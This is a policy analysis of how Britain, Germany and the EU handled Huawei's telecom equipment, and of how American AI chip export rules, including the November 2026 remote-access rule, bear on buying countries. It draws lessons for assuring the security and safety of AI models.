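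The 35% cap was meant to prevent dependence on Huawei while letting each operator use two suppliers of radio equipment, and it had little to do with the quality of Huawei's code. The NCSC thought that without a limit Britain might well become dependent on Huawei within three years, because Huawei's equipment was cheap and good. In effect, the government was protecting the operators' ability to buy from someone else, much as Hirschman would have advised.

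The cap lasted less than six months. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which meant that American firms needed a licence to supply it. But Huawei could still design its own chips and pay TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. On 15 May 2020 the American government blocked this by widening its foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Factories anywhere in the world now needed an American licence to make chips to Huawei's designs with American equipment, which practically every advanced factory uses.

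Huawei would have to rebuild its products around other chips from less familiar sources. British officials reviewed the consequences, and the NCSC worried that neither it nor the evaluation centre could give enough assurance about some of the new products. On 14 July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the restrictions announced that year would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

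The American sanctions also covered the evaluation centre, because it was part of Huawei's British business, which was on the Entity List. The centre's productivity suffered, and in November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a new company that was not on the list. The board described this as the only way to keep it open.

The chip rule was probably not the whole reason for the ban. In March 2020, two months before the rule, 38 Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled to demand Huawei's removal. American officials had also warned allies that they might share less intelligence with countries that used Huawei. And the rule explains the end of new purchases better than it explains the removal of equipment already installed, which contained chips the inspectors knew. Still, the rule changed the technical advice, so ministers could no longer cite their own experts in defence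 of the cap. The United States neither bought nor sold the equipment, but it helped undo a British decision by restricting the chips Huawei could use.

### What Britain obtained

The board's last full account before the ban took effect covers 2020. It distinguishes faults that Huawei could fix one at a time from the way the company worked.

| What Britain wanted | Position at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|
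| Access to source code | Granted since 2010 |
| Source code that matches the software in use | Shown for 8 product builds during the year; Huawei promised it for all official releases to British operators from December 2020 |
| Replacement of the outdated operating system | 52% of affected boards updated, 23% out of support, 25% still to do |
| Repair of reported vulnerabilities | Complete for 2020, including the critical flaws that inspectors had found in broadband equipment in 2019 |
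| Better software engineering overall | "No overall improvement" during the year |

The repairs were substantial. Replacing a circuit board usually required a site visit, and the oversight board called the progress remarkable during a pandemic. To fix the broadband flaws, Huawei rewrote part of the faulty code, which the inspectors then re-examined. Britain could check all of this, so it could confirm that Huawei had met its requirement. Its networks were probably safer as a result, at least against the flaws that the inspectors knew about.

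But the inspectors kept finding new flaws of the same kind. In its response to the 2021 report, Huawei quoted the board's words "sustained progress" (Capacity, *Try harder disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*). The board had used them about specific problems from earlier reports, and it still described Huawei's engineering defects as serious and systematic.

Huawei may have made repairs without improving its engineering because repairs cost less. A repair affects a single product and takes weeks or months. Better engineering means retraining thousands of programmers and reworking code that the company sells to operators all over the world, so Huawei would have paid for a worldwide change to satisfy one country. This is the precedent problem from the worked example. But the improvement would also have pleased other customers, which may be why Huawei announced a worldwide programme.

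In Huawei's defence, the company had planned to spend its $2 billion over five years, and Britain announced the ban in the second. Large organisations rarely change how they write software that quickly, so the 2020 result shows only that Britain hadn't seen the programme succeed, not that it had failed. Better engineering also couldn't have changed who controls Huawei. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a company can't promise a foreign customer an exemption.

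### How far rival vendors explain the result

Britain could drop Huawei because Ericsson and Nokia also sold 5G equipment. If they hadn't, a ban would have left Britain without 5G, and Huawei would have known it. Even with these alternatives, the operators faced years of work, so a ban would be expensive. But the threat of one was somewhat credible from the beginning, especially after Australia barred Huawei from its national broadband network in 2012.

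Competition is a weaker explanation for the inspections, because Britain had no comparable centre for Ericsson's or Nokia's code. If rivalry alone made vendors open their code, they would have had the same reason to do so. Huawei accepted inspection because the government distrusted it and the company badly wanted a large Western customer as a reference for others. It could also easily offer similar access elsewhere, and it opened a security lab in Bonn in 2018 and a "transparency centre" in Brussels in 2019, where officials and customers could examine its products.

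Huawei was the second supplier for many operators, and its low prices helped them bargain with Ericsson and Nokia. This fits the bargaining example when the price can change. Buyers imposed the extra security terms on Huawei, the least trusted company, and it met them partly to offset that distrust.

Switching to Huawei's rivals removed the risk of Chinese control, but it didn't give Britain verified code. The Oversight Board expected new telecom security legislation to improve every vendor's equipment and hoped it would keep such basic problems from becoming endemic in anybody's products. This suggests that officials did not assume the European companies' engineering was sound. Nobody outside government can compare the three vendors, because only Huawei's faults were published in annual reports.

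Leaving Huawei also reduced Britain's influence over the equipment that remained. The board expected operators to send far fewer new products for evaluation after the July decision. It also reported that uncertainty about the coming law had led to a "contractual matter" that in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose what the centre examined. The board didn't explain the dispute, so it may be weak evidence of Huawei's motives. But Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported that year, even though it had lost its future 5G sales in Britain by July. Operators were still using its equipment, as TechRadar pointed out in *UK experts criticise Huawei progress on addressing security issues*, and broadband companies were still customers.

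Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in 2021, and in October 2022 the government used it to turn the advice on Huawei into legal orders to 35 operators. The orders placed obligations on the operators that bought the equipment, not on Huawei.

### Germany asked for declarations

Germany depended on Huawei more than Britain did. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that campaigns against Chinese equipment, estimated that Chinese vendors had supplied 59% of Germany's 5G radio equipment by 2022. China was also a vital market for German carmakers, and successive governments avoided naming Huawei in law.

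Germany's IT Security Act of 2021 relied mainly on manufacturers' promises. Before an operator could use a critical component, its manufacturer had to declare itself trustworthy and explain how it would prevent the component from being used for sabotage or spying. The operator also had to notify the Interior Ministry, which could forbid the component if it was likely to harm public security. A false declaration was grounds for a ban. But a declaration provides very little assurance, because a company under pressure from its own government would sign the same text as an honest one.

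The Interior Ministry began a review of Chinese components already in the networks in 2023. In July 2024 it announced agreements with the three established mobile operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators agreed to remove Huawei's and ZTE's critical components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026, and to replace the critical functions of the Chinese software that manages their access and transport networks by the end of 2029. They could keep the antennas. An antenna managed by another company's software is less dangerous than one that Huawei can update, but engineers disagree about how much less.

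Neither Britain nor Germany obtained a binding commitment from Huawei to improve its engineering. Britain asked for far more evidence than Germany and learned far more, but both then turned to removing Huawei's equipment. Germany's agreements were milder than Britain's measures and came four years later. They bound the network operators, which accepted them partly to avoid something harsher.

### The European Union's toolbox and the fight over its replacement

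The EU acted early but left decisions to its member states. Its joint assessment of 5G risks, published in October 2019, warned about suppliers from "hostile" countries or countries without democratic checks, but did not explicitly warn against China, as ChinaFile noted in *The Future of Huawei in Europe* (2019). The EU published its 5G toolbox in January 2020, a day after Britain announced its cap. The toolbox recommended that states assess each supplier's risk, restrict high-risk suppliers, exclude them from the most sensitive parts of the network, and make sure operators used more than one vendor.

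The toolbox was voluntary, and states used it unevenly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed progress in June 2023 and declared that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers. By then, 24 of the 27 members had adopted or were preparing laws that let them restrict suppliers, but only 10 had imposed restrictions. Suppliers could see that more states wanted the power to exclude them than were ready to use it, which weakened the threat.

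On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed making the restrictions mandatory in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act known as CSA2. The European Parliament's summary, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, describes the proposal as building on the toolbox. The Commission would designate countries that raise cybersecurity concerns and could then restrict components from suppliers that those countries control. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026), a country would control a company if it could exercise "a decisive influence" over it, directly or through intermediaries. The rules would cover many sectors, including energy, transport and cloud computing, so they could apply to Chinese AI services as well as antennas. Mobile operators would have three years to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of their 5G networks.

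The law firm Jones Day added in *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) that designated suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, public contracts and standard-setting. The proposal deals with who controls a supplier, which better code can't change, so it would not require Huawei to improve anything.

Governments resisted from the spring onwards, mainly over who should decide. By May 2026 several doubted the mechanism for identifying high-risk suppliers and had asked lawyers at the Council of the EU, which represents member states, whether the EU had the power to create it, according to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Telecom ministers called it the most controversial part of the proposal in June, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers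 from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. In July governments asked for a greater role in decisions about suppliers and countries, as Tar reported in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (2026). By the autumn they also wanted a more flexible removal deadline that took account of the risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

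A case at the EU's top court strengthened the governments' claim that national security is their responsibility. Elisa, an Estonian operator, had asked its government in 2022 for permission to use Huawei equipment. In March 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the court, concluded that states may exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a security risk, provided the measure is proportionate (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24*, 2026). Her opinion does not bind the judges, as Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court* stresses.

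Operators objected to the cost of removing Huawei's equipment. The chief executives of 17 European telecom companies warned in a joint statement that removal could use up the money for building 5G and 6G networks and disrupt service. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, reported their warning favorably. In November, Deutsche Telekom called on the German government to oppose the law, according to Seyfferth's *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act* (2026). Companies that had bought cheaply from Huawei were now its most useful allies in Europe, because the switching cost that should have worried them when they signed had become an argument for keeping the supplier.

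China also put pressure on the EU. In April its commerce ministry told the Commission that it might investigate European firms and take reciprocal measures if the EU designated China or listed Chinese companies, according to *EU Cybersecurity Reform Marks Strategic Shift in Approach to Chinese Technology*, from NTD, a broadcaster hostile to the Chinese government. European governments had reason to take the threat seriously. After Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020, Ericsson's share of a major contract with the state-owned operator China Mobile fell from about 11% to about 2%.

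At the end of November 2026, the member states dropped the plan to designate countries, for fear of such retaliation. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) both credit the news to Politico. The EU would instead judge individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove their equipment, so Huawei gains little. A Chinese company not yet listed gains more, because the Commission could no longer treat it as high-risk because of its country's designation. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries would weaken the EU's influence. The governments must still agree a text with the Parliament before the proposal can become law.

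### The American campaign

The United States has no large maker of mobile network equipment, so it asked allies to buy from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung instead of Huawei. In 2020 the State Department organised this effort as the Clean Network, starting with a demand that 5G traffic to American diplomatic posts avoid Chinese equipment. In August it widened the programme to app stores, apps, cloud services and undersea cables. By the end of the year the department counted about 60 countries and 200 telecom companies as members.

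Washington backed the request with threats and money. In 2019 the American ambassador to Germany warned Berlin in a letter that intelligence cooperation might suffer if Huawei built Germany's 5G network. In January 2021 an American development bank agreed to help Ecuador refinance its debts to China, on condition that Ecuador keep Chinese suppliers out of its telecom networks. Washington pressed buyers over which vendors they chose, but did not ask the vendors to open their code or report their flaws.

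Membership in the Clean Network did not reliably predict whether a country excluded Huawei. Brazil endorsed the network's principles in November 2020, but a year later it let operators use Huawei in commercial 5G networks and kept the company out only of a separate government network. Germany resisted the campaign in 2020 but signed agreements to remove Huawei equipment in 2024, under another American president and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made German officials warier of depending on rival states. Most Gulf states kept Huawei in their 5G networks, while India pushed Chinese vendors out of its own largely through a rule on trusted sources. Australia had banned Huawei in August 2018, well before the campaign was named.

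It is hard to isolate the effect of the American campaign, because the countries most open to American pressure were often already the most worried about China. Britain is the clearest case. A year of American warnings had produced a 35% cap there, and the chip rule, which let Washington change the product itself, turned the cap into a ban in two months.

### What carries over to AI

Telecom buyers could mix vendors in a way that AI chip buyers can't. International standards, written by an alliance of industry bodies called 3GPP, let a phone or a network core work with radio equipment from any vendor, so an operator can run Ericsson in one region and Huawei in another. But the standards had gaps. Early 5G equipment depended on existing 4G equipment, and the two worked properly together only if they came from the same vendor, so an operator that replaced Huawei's 5G equipment often had to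 replace its Huawei 4G equipment too. No shared standard of this kind covers Nvidia's and Huawei's AI chips. AI models are easier to switch between, since many developers accept requests in much the same format.

Radio equipment stays in use for seven to ten years, which is why Britain needed seven years to remove Huawei's equipment and Germany needed five. An organisation can replace an AI model in weeks, so a threat to leave a model developer would cost less to carry out and is more believable than a threat to leave Huawei was. But when models are replaced this quickly, any safety assurance is also valid for less time. Inspectors in Banbury needed two years to match some of Huawei's products to their source code, even though those products changed slowly. A ministry that spends six months testing a model may find that the developer has already replaced it. Data centres are more like radio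 masts, because the buyer is committed to the choice for years.

By 2020 Britain had three realistic suppliers of radio equipment, and removing Huawei left two. The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than that, but the supply of models is far less so, with several capable developers in both the United States and China. Britain got its special terms from Huawei more because the company was anxious to overcome suspicion than because there were other vendors, so the wider choice of models may help buyers less than it seems to. A Chinese developer that wants to enter a wary market has a similar motive to accept inspection, while an American company whose services are already in high demand has less of one.

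The greatest difference is that inspectors can read source code but cannot read a model's parameters in the same way. An inspector can point to an unsafe function in the code, the vendor can rewrite it, and the inspector can check that the flaw is gone. With a model, evaluators mostly test behaviour by giving it many tasks and recording what it does. They can show that a fault exists, but not that none remains, as the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards illustrated. Retraining the model to remove a fault may also change its other behaviour, so the evaluators have to start again.

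Binary equivalence is the exception, because it is much easier to check for open-weight AI models. A buyer who downloads one can confirm in minutes that the file is identical to the one the evaluators tested, by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each. The developer of a hosted model could change it overnight, and the buyer has to trust the developer or an auditor with access to its systems. A government that wants something like the Banbury centre for hosted models would need the right to examine the model that is running, which is a larger request than a copy of the code.

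Britain's experience also concerns only security. Britain asked whether outsiders could break into or misuse equipment, and never had to ask whether a router might help a user do something dangerous. But one lesson probably applies to both security and safety requirements. Britain could verify that Huawei had fixed a given fault, but not that the company had become better at avoiding faults. A government that asks an AI developer for incident reports and repairs is asking for the kind of thing Huawei delivered. A government that asks for a safer way of building models should expect to wait years, and should decide in advance what evidence would persuade it.

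## What do American chip export rules require of buying countries?

In 2020, an American chip rule undid Britain's compromise with Huawei. Countries that buy AI chips now face such rules directly, because American export law covers almost every advanced AI chip, wherever it is made. The rules require data-centre companies to find out who uses their chips and to limit what Chinese companies can rent. In some countries, buyers also need an American licence before they can receive the chips. The rules set no conditions on how the AI models that run on the chips behave.

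The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licences. It decides who needs a licence mainly by sorting countries into groups, and it has redrawn the groups several times since 2022.

### The three tiers of 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Until then, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, to other countries under an American arms embargo, and to a few dozen more that Washington considered risky, including the Gulf states. The new rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, 2025). BIS added exceptions that depended on a country's tier.

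The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, such as Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy freely. China, Russia and about twenty other embargoed countries made up the bottom tier, and BIS would normally have refused licences for them. The remaining 120 or so countries formed the middle tier, including India, the Gulf states, Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland.

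Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) identified quantity limits as the main means of control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A middle-tier country could have imported 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could have doubled that limit. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer would not have counted toward it.

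A company could escape the country limit by becoming a validated end user, a buyer that BIS approves in advance. Companies based in the top tier could apply for "universal" status, which covered data centres in many countries, but they could place no more than 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. Companies based in the middle tier could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time and allowed up to about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027. Both kinds of company would have had to meet security conditions, which included:

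- cybersecurity at the level of FedRAMP High, the standard that American agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud
- physical protection for the data centre and vetting of its staff
- screening of customers, so that prohibited users could not reach the chips
- management of the risks from suppliers in embargoed countries
- regular reports to BIS on the chips, and visits by American officials.

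BIS (2025) gave companies 120 days to comply with the rule in general, and a year for three paragraphs of the security conditions.

BIS never enforced any of this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in February 2025 that the limits would drive middle-tier countries to Chinese suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

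The possibility of buying from China may therefore have helped middle-tier states escape an American demand. If so, they also lost the strictest security standard anyone had proposed for data centres abroad, which fits the earlier point that a second supplier makes it easier to remove a safeguard than to obtain one. But this is weak evidence of the buyers' own leverage, because a new administration had come to power, American companies wanted the sales, and Huawei had very few chips to offer instead.

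### Guidance on Huawei chips, and sales to China

On the day it announced the rescission, BIS also issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. General Prohibition 10, an American export regulation, forbids anyone to buy, use, service or finance an item if they know that someone broke the export rules in making or moving it. BIS reasoned that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were probably made with American technology, and probably without the necessary licence, so a company using them in any country might be breaking American law. BIS first declared that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world was a violation, then softened this to a warning about the risk.

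China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law on foreign sanctions. A data-centre company that wanted both Nvidia and Huawei chips therefore risked penalties from both governments. The American threat probably weighed more, since a company that lost access to Nvidia had no good alternative. That threat worked like the penalty for buying from B in the bargaining example.

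In separate guidance that day, BIS warned that companies might need a licence to provide chips or cloud computing for training a Chinese company's model if they knew the model would serve military or weapons purposes. Renting out computing power for ordinary commercial use remained legal.

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its controls on China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made sales of the H200 possible, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. BIS had generally refused applications to export such chips to China, but it would now consider them case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026). The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

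The rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and it requires the Chinese buyer to screen its customers so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely. Applicants must also give BIS a list of certain remote users, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Independent testers in the United States must check the chip's performance and security before export. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem" (BIS (2026)).

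In March 2026, press reports described a draft rule for the rest of the world that tied the largest chip purchases to investment in the United States and to security promises from the buyer's government. Two months later BIS issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Exporters need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. The firm could still rent the same chips from a Singaporean company.

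### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS closed that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that takes effect immediately but that BIS can revise after 60 days of public comment. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule and directed its release, according to BIS (2026).

The rule formally removes the three tiers and the worldwide licence requirement. In their place, it restores the licence requirements for three older country groups, which BIS calls D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:1 consists largely of former Soviet and communist states, including Kazakhstan. D:4 lists countries that concern Washington because of missile technology, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and the other Gulf monarchies. D:5 is the arms-embargo list, which includes China. India is in none of the three,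 because BIS groups it with close partners for most purposes.

It also adds a licence requirement for five countries that BIS considers more likely than usual to be routes for diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need the new licence in these five countries if someone files monthly reports on the shipments (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

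| Destination | 2025 tiers, never enforced | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany, Japan | No limit | No country licence |
| India, Poland, Switzerland | Limit on quantity | No country licence |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Qatar | Limit on quantity | Licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Limit on quantity | Licence, except for American companies |
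| China | Refusal in almost all cases | Licence, with case-by-case review up to about the H200 |

India has gained most from the change, going from a proposed limit to no country licence. The Gulf states again import chips under individually negotiated licences, as they did before 2025. Malaysia and Singapore are worse off than before the tiers, when their companies could usually import advanced chips without Washington's permission. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* reports that American officials had begun to prepare licences for Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025, as investment in data centres there surged.

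The exemption for American companies could affect who owns the AI infrastructure in the five countries. Amazon can bring Nvidia chips into Malaysia by reporting them, while a Malaysian cloud company has to apply and wait for approval. A government that wants a domestic operator, because it can impose its own terms on one more easily, must first persuade BIS to approve the chips. Buying through Amazon is faster but puts the data centre under an operator that has to obey American law.

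The biggest change is the control on remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. Exporters now need a licence to ship chips to any country if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or to their subsidiaries. BIS sets the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking who will use the computing power.

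A data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received its chips also needs a licence. A data centre that was already serving them when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face what the rule calls "future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it doesn't regard them as the same kind of threat.

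The rule also affects countries that want to design their own chips. Factories that make the most advanced chips must presume that a new design is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to rebut that presumption for designers in countries that need a licence. This would make it harder for a Gulf or Malaysian company to avoid American licensing by designing its own processor and having it made in Taiwan.

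BIS threatens governments as well as companies. Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports, requiring new licences, lowering the country's status in the export control system, or adding the people and firms involved to the Entity List. The rule doesn't define toleration, so a government that wants to avoid these penalties will probably inspect its data centres and prosecute smugglers on Washington's behalf, even though it has signed no agreement to do so.

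### How many chips the threshold allows

Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It therefore takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, and far fewer of the newer chips.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips that reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
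| GB200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 and Rubin in racks of 72 chips, so a Chinese customer can rent fewer than three racks of GB300s, or little more than one rack of Rubins, before the operator needs a licence.

Computing power below the threshold is enough to serve a modest number of users and do small training runs, but far too little to train a leading model of 2026 in a reasonable time. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower connections between chips. That cluster had about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so 760 H800s, roughly the number that fits under the threshold, would have needed about five months instead of two.

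BIS anticipated that customers might split their orders, so the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones together. Linked sites use a network to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unit. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies without anyone needing a licence for remote access, but it would have trouble training one large model on them.

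### What a data centre with American and Chinese customers has to do

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre with 5,000 GB300 chips, renting 4,000 to an American software firm and 1,000 to a Chinese AI developer. A week before the rule appeared, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. This company would meet the quota with 80%, but it would still have a problem with BIS, which looks at the absolute amount of computing power, not the share.

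The company first has to find out who its customers are. BIS expects data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country, so a tenant registered in Singapore might count as Chinese. The company then has to add up the computing power that such tenants can use, including at linked sites. Here the total is 1,000 × 60,000, or 60 million TPP, five times the threshold. Operators may also have to decide whether to combine the computing power used by several small Chinese tenants, because Wiley describes the threshold in terms of an entity and Morrison Foerster in terms of companies. A cautious operator would combine it.

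If the Chinese tenant only runs a shopping app's recommendations, the exemption should apply. Otherwise the company has until 17 February to get a licence, cut the tenant to fewer than 200 chips, or end the contract. It could move the tenant to a separate, unconnected site, as Morrison Foerster suggests operators consider, but the same threshold would apply there.

The rules also affect the American customer. If it wants 500 more chips, the Malaysian company probably needs a licence because the chips are going to a Malaysian buyer. While the Chinese tenant remains above the threshold, the exporter also needs a second licence, even though the new chips are for someone else, because the control applies to the whole data centre. If the operator were American, only the second licence would be necessary. Either way, the operator can avoid the need for the second licence by turning away large Chinese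 customers.

A government ministry that rents from the same company does not have to do anything. It can run a downloaded Chinese model such as Qwen on the chips, because the remote-access control depends on who receives the computing power, not on who trained the model. If Alibaba ran the model for the ministry from the same data centre, the chips Alibaba used would probably count towards the threshold. The rule therefore allows most mixing across layers, at least when the Chinese part is an open-weight model, but makes it harder for Chinese companies to sell services that run on American chips.

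Suppliers and lenders have reacted before February. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the firm's estimate that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. These early and partly second-hand reports suggest that companies are going further than the rule requires. In Malaysia, for example, BIS requires licences, but some suppliers seem to have stopped shipping altogether.

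### Washington's reasons and the industry's objections

BIS argues that remote access made the existing controls pointless. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could rent it in Johor and train the same model. BIS warns that such models could help armed forces and intelligence services develop weapons of mass destruction, plan cyberattacks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. If controls on buying chips are justified, leaving rental uncontrolled is hard to defend.

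The five country licences exist because of diversion, for which the evidence is strong in general but less precise for each country. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China, which would be very roughly a million H100s. Nanos and colleagues also point to trade statistics. By value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China, because China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it sent them. The servers that make up the difference reach China through other countries.

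Much of it could be legal trade in ordinary servers, as the article acknowledges. The article argues that many are AI servers because those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. The prices are good circumstantial evidence about the trade as a whole, but they can't show which companies broke the rules or whether a government ignored violations. American officials also suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan.

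Nanos and colleagues think that the largest source of re-exported chips is the United States. They add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Data centres in Malaysia therefore face a restriction that their American competitors do not, which weakens the claim that the rule is only about denying China computing power. BIS may have lacked the authority to go further, because it regulates exports and a chip that stays in the United States is not exported. Congress could still widen the controls, and the House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act.

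Lawyers for the industry object to how the new rule treats contracts that companies signed based on BIS's old position on renting. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements as contestable, and it recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on the method for adding up linked sites. If an operator connected two data centres so that one could take over when the other failed, BIS may count them as one.

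In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) supported some restrictions on China but warned, four days before BIS released the rule, that badly designed ones would harm American interests. Nvidia has long argued that if American companies don't supply the world, Huawei will. Huawei seems unlikely to do this on a large scale in the next year or two, because it has few chips to spare and the United States has threatened anyone who uses them. Nvidia's argument will get stronger if Chinese production grows, and a country whose Nvidia orders have just been stopped has more reason to prepare for that.

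### Conditions on security, none on safety

Every American condition described here is a security requirement. The US government wants to know where the chips are, who owns the data centre and who is using it. The validated end-user programme would have added protection against hackers and dishonest staff. The Diffusion Rule's control on AI models only governed where companies could send the parameters of the most advanced closed models, and the November rule removes it. The "independent testing" in the H200 rule applies to the chip.

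BIS justifies the rule partly by citing dangers that safety researchers also worry about, such as models that help people make weapons of mass destruction. But the rule addresses those dangers by keeping computing power away from certain countries. A company in Brazil could get a licence, keep every Chinese customer out, and meet all of these conditions while training a model with no safeguards against helping to make a biological weapon.

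BIS reviews applications for remote access case by case, so it could attach safety terms to a licence, and a buying state could ask for them. But a state doesn't need American permission to require testing or incident reports from its developers, and it would gain little from putting that requirement into a licence that American officials can rewrite.

The records that operators must keep to comply may be more useful. They list each operator's customers, who owns those customers and how much computing power each one uses. Most governments have never had such records for the data centres on their territory. Malaysia or Brazil could require operators to give its own regulator a copy. The regulator would then know which companies have enough computing power to train a powerful model, and could direct its safety requirements at them. American-owned data centres don't need the new country licence,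 so the government would have to insist on the same terms for them, and their operators are the best placed to ask Washington for help in refusing.

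## What happens when countries are told to choose a side?

American chip rules restrict what a country may do with the chips it imports, and in 2026 American officials also considered restricting which AI groups a country may join. In August, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter warning 35 governments that they couldn't belong to both the American-led and the Chinese-led groups. The department had apparently not sent the letter by early November, and Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both, was still buying from both sides. But no supplier from either side is publicly known to have accepted a safety requirement to keep Kazakhstan's business.

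### What the two sides offer and ask

The United States and six partners, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, launched Pax Silica in December 2025 by signing a declaration on AI supply chains. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The EU signed on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

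Signatories of the Pax Silica declaration say they seek to build only "trusted" networks and data centres, free from the control of countries of concern, and to coordinate how they enforce rules protecting sensitive technology. The full text, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, never names China or Huawei. A government that followed it strictly would replace its Huawei networks, much as the United States urged through its Clean Network programme in 2020. But the declaration isn't binding, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have joined even though most Gulf states kept Huawei in their 5G networks.

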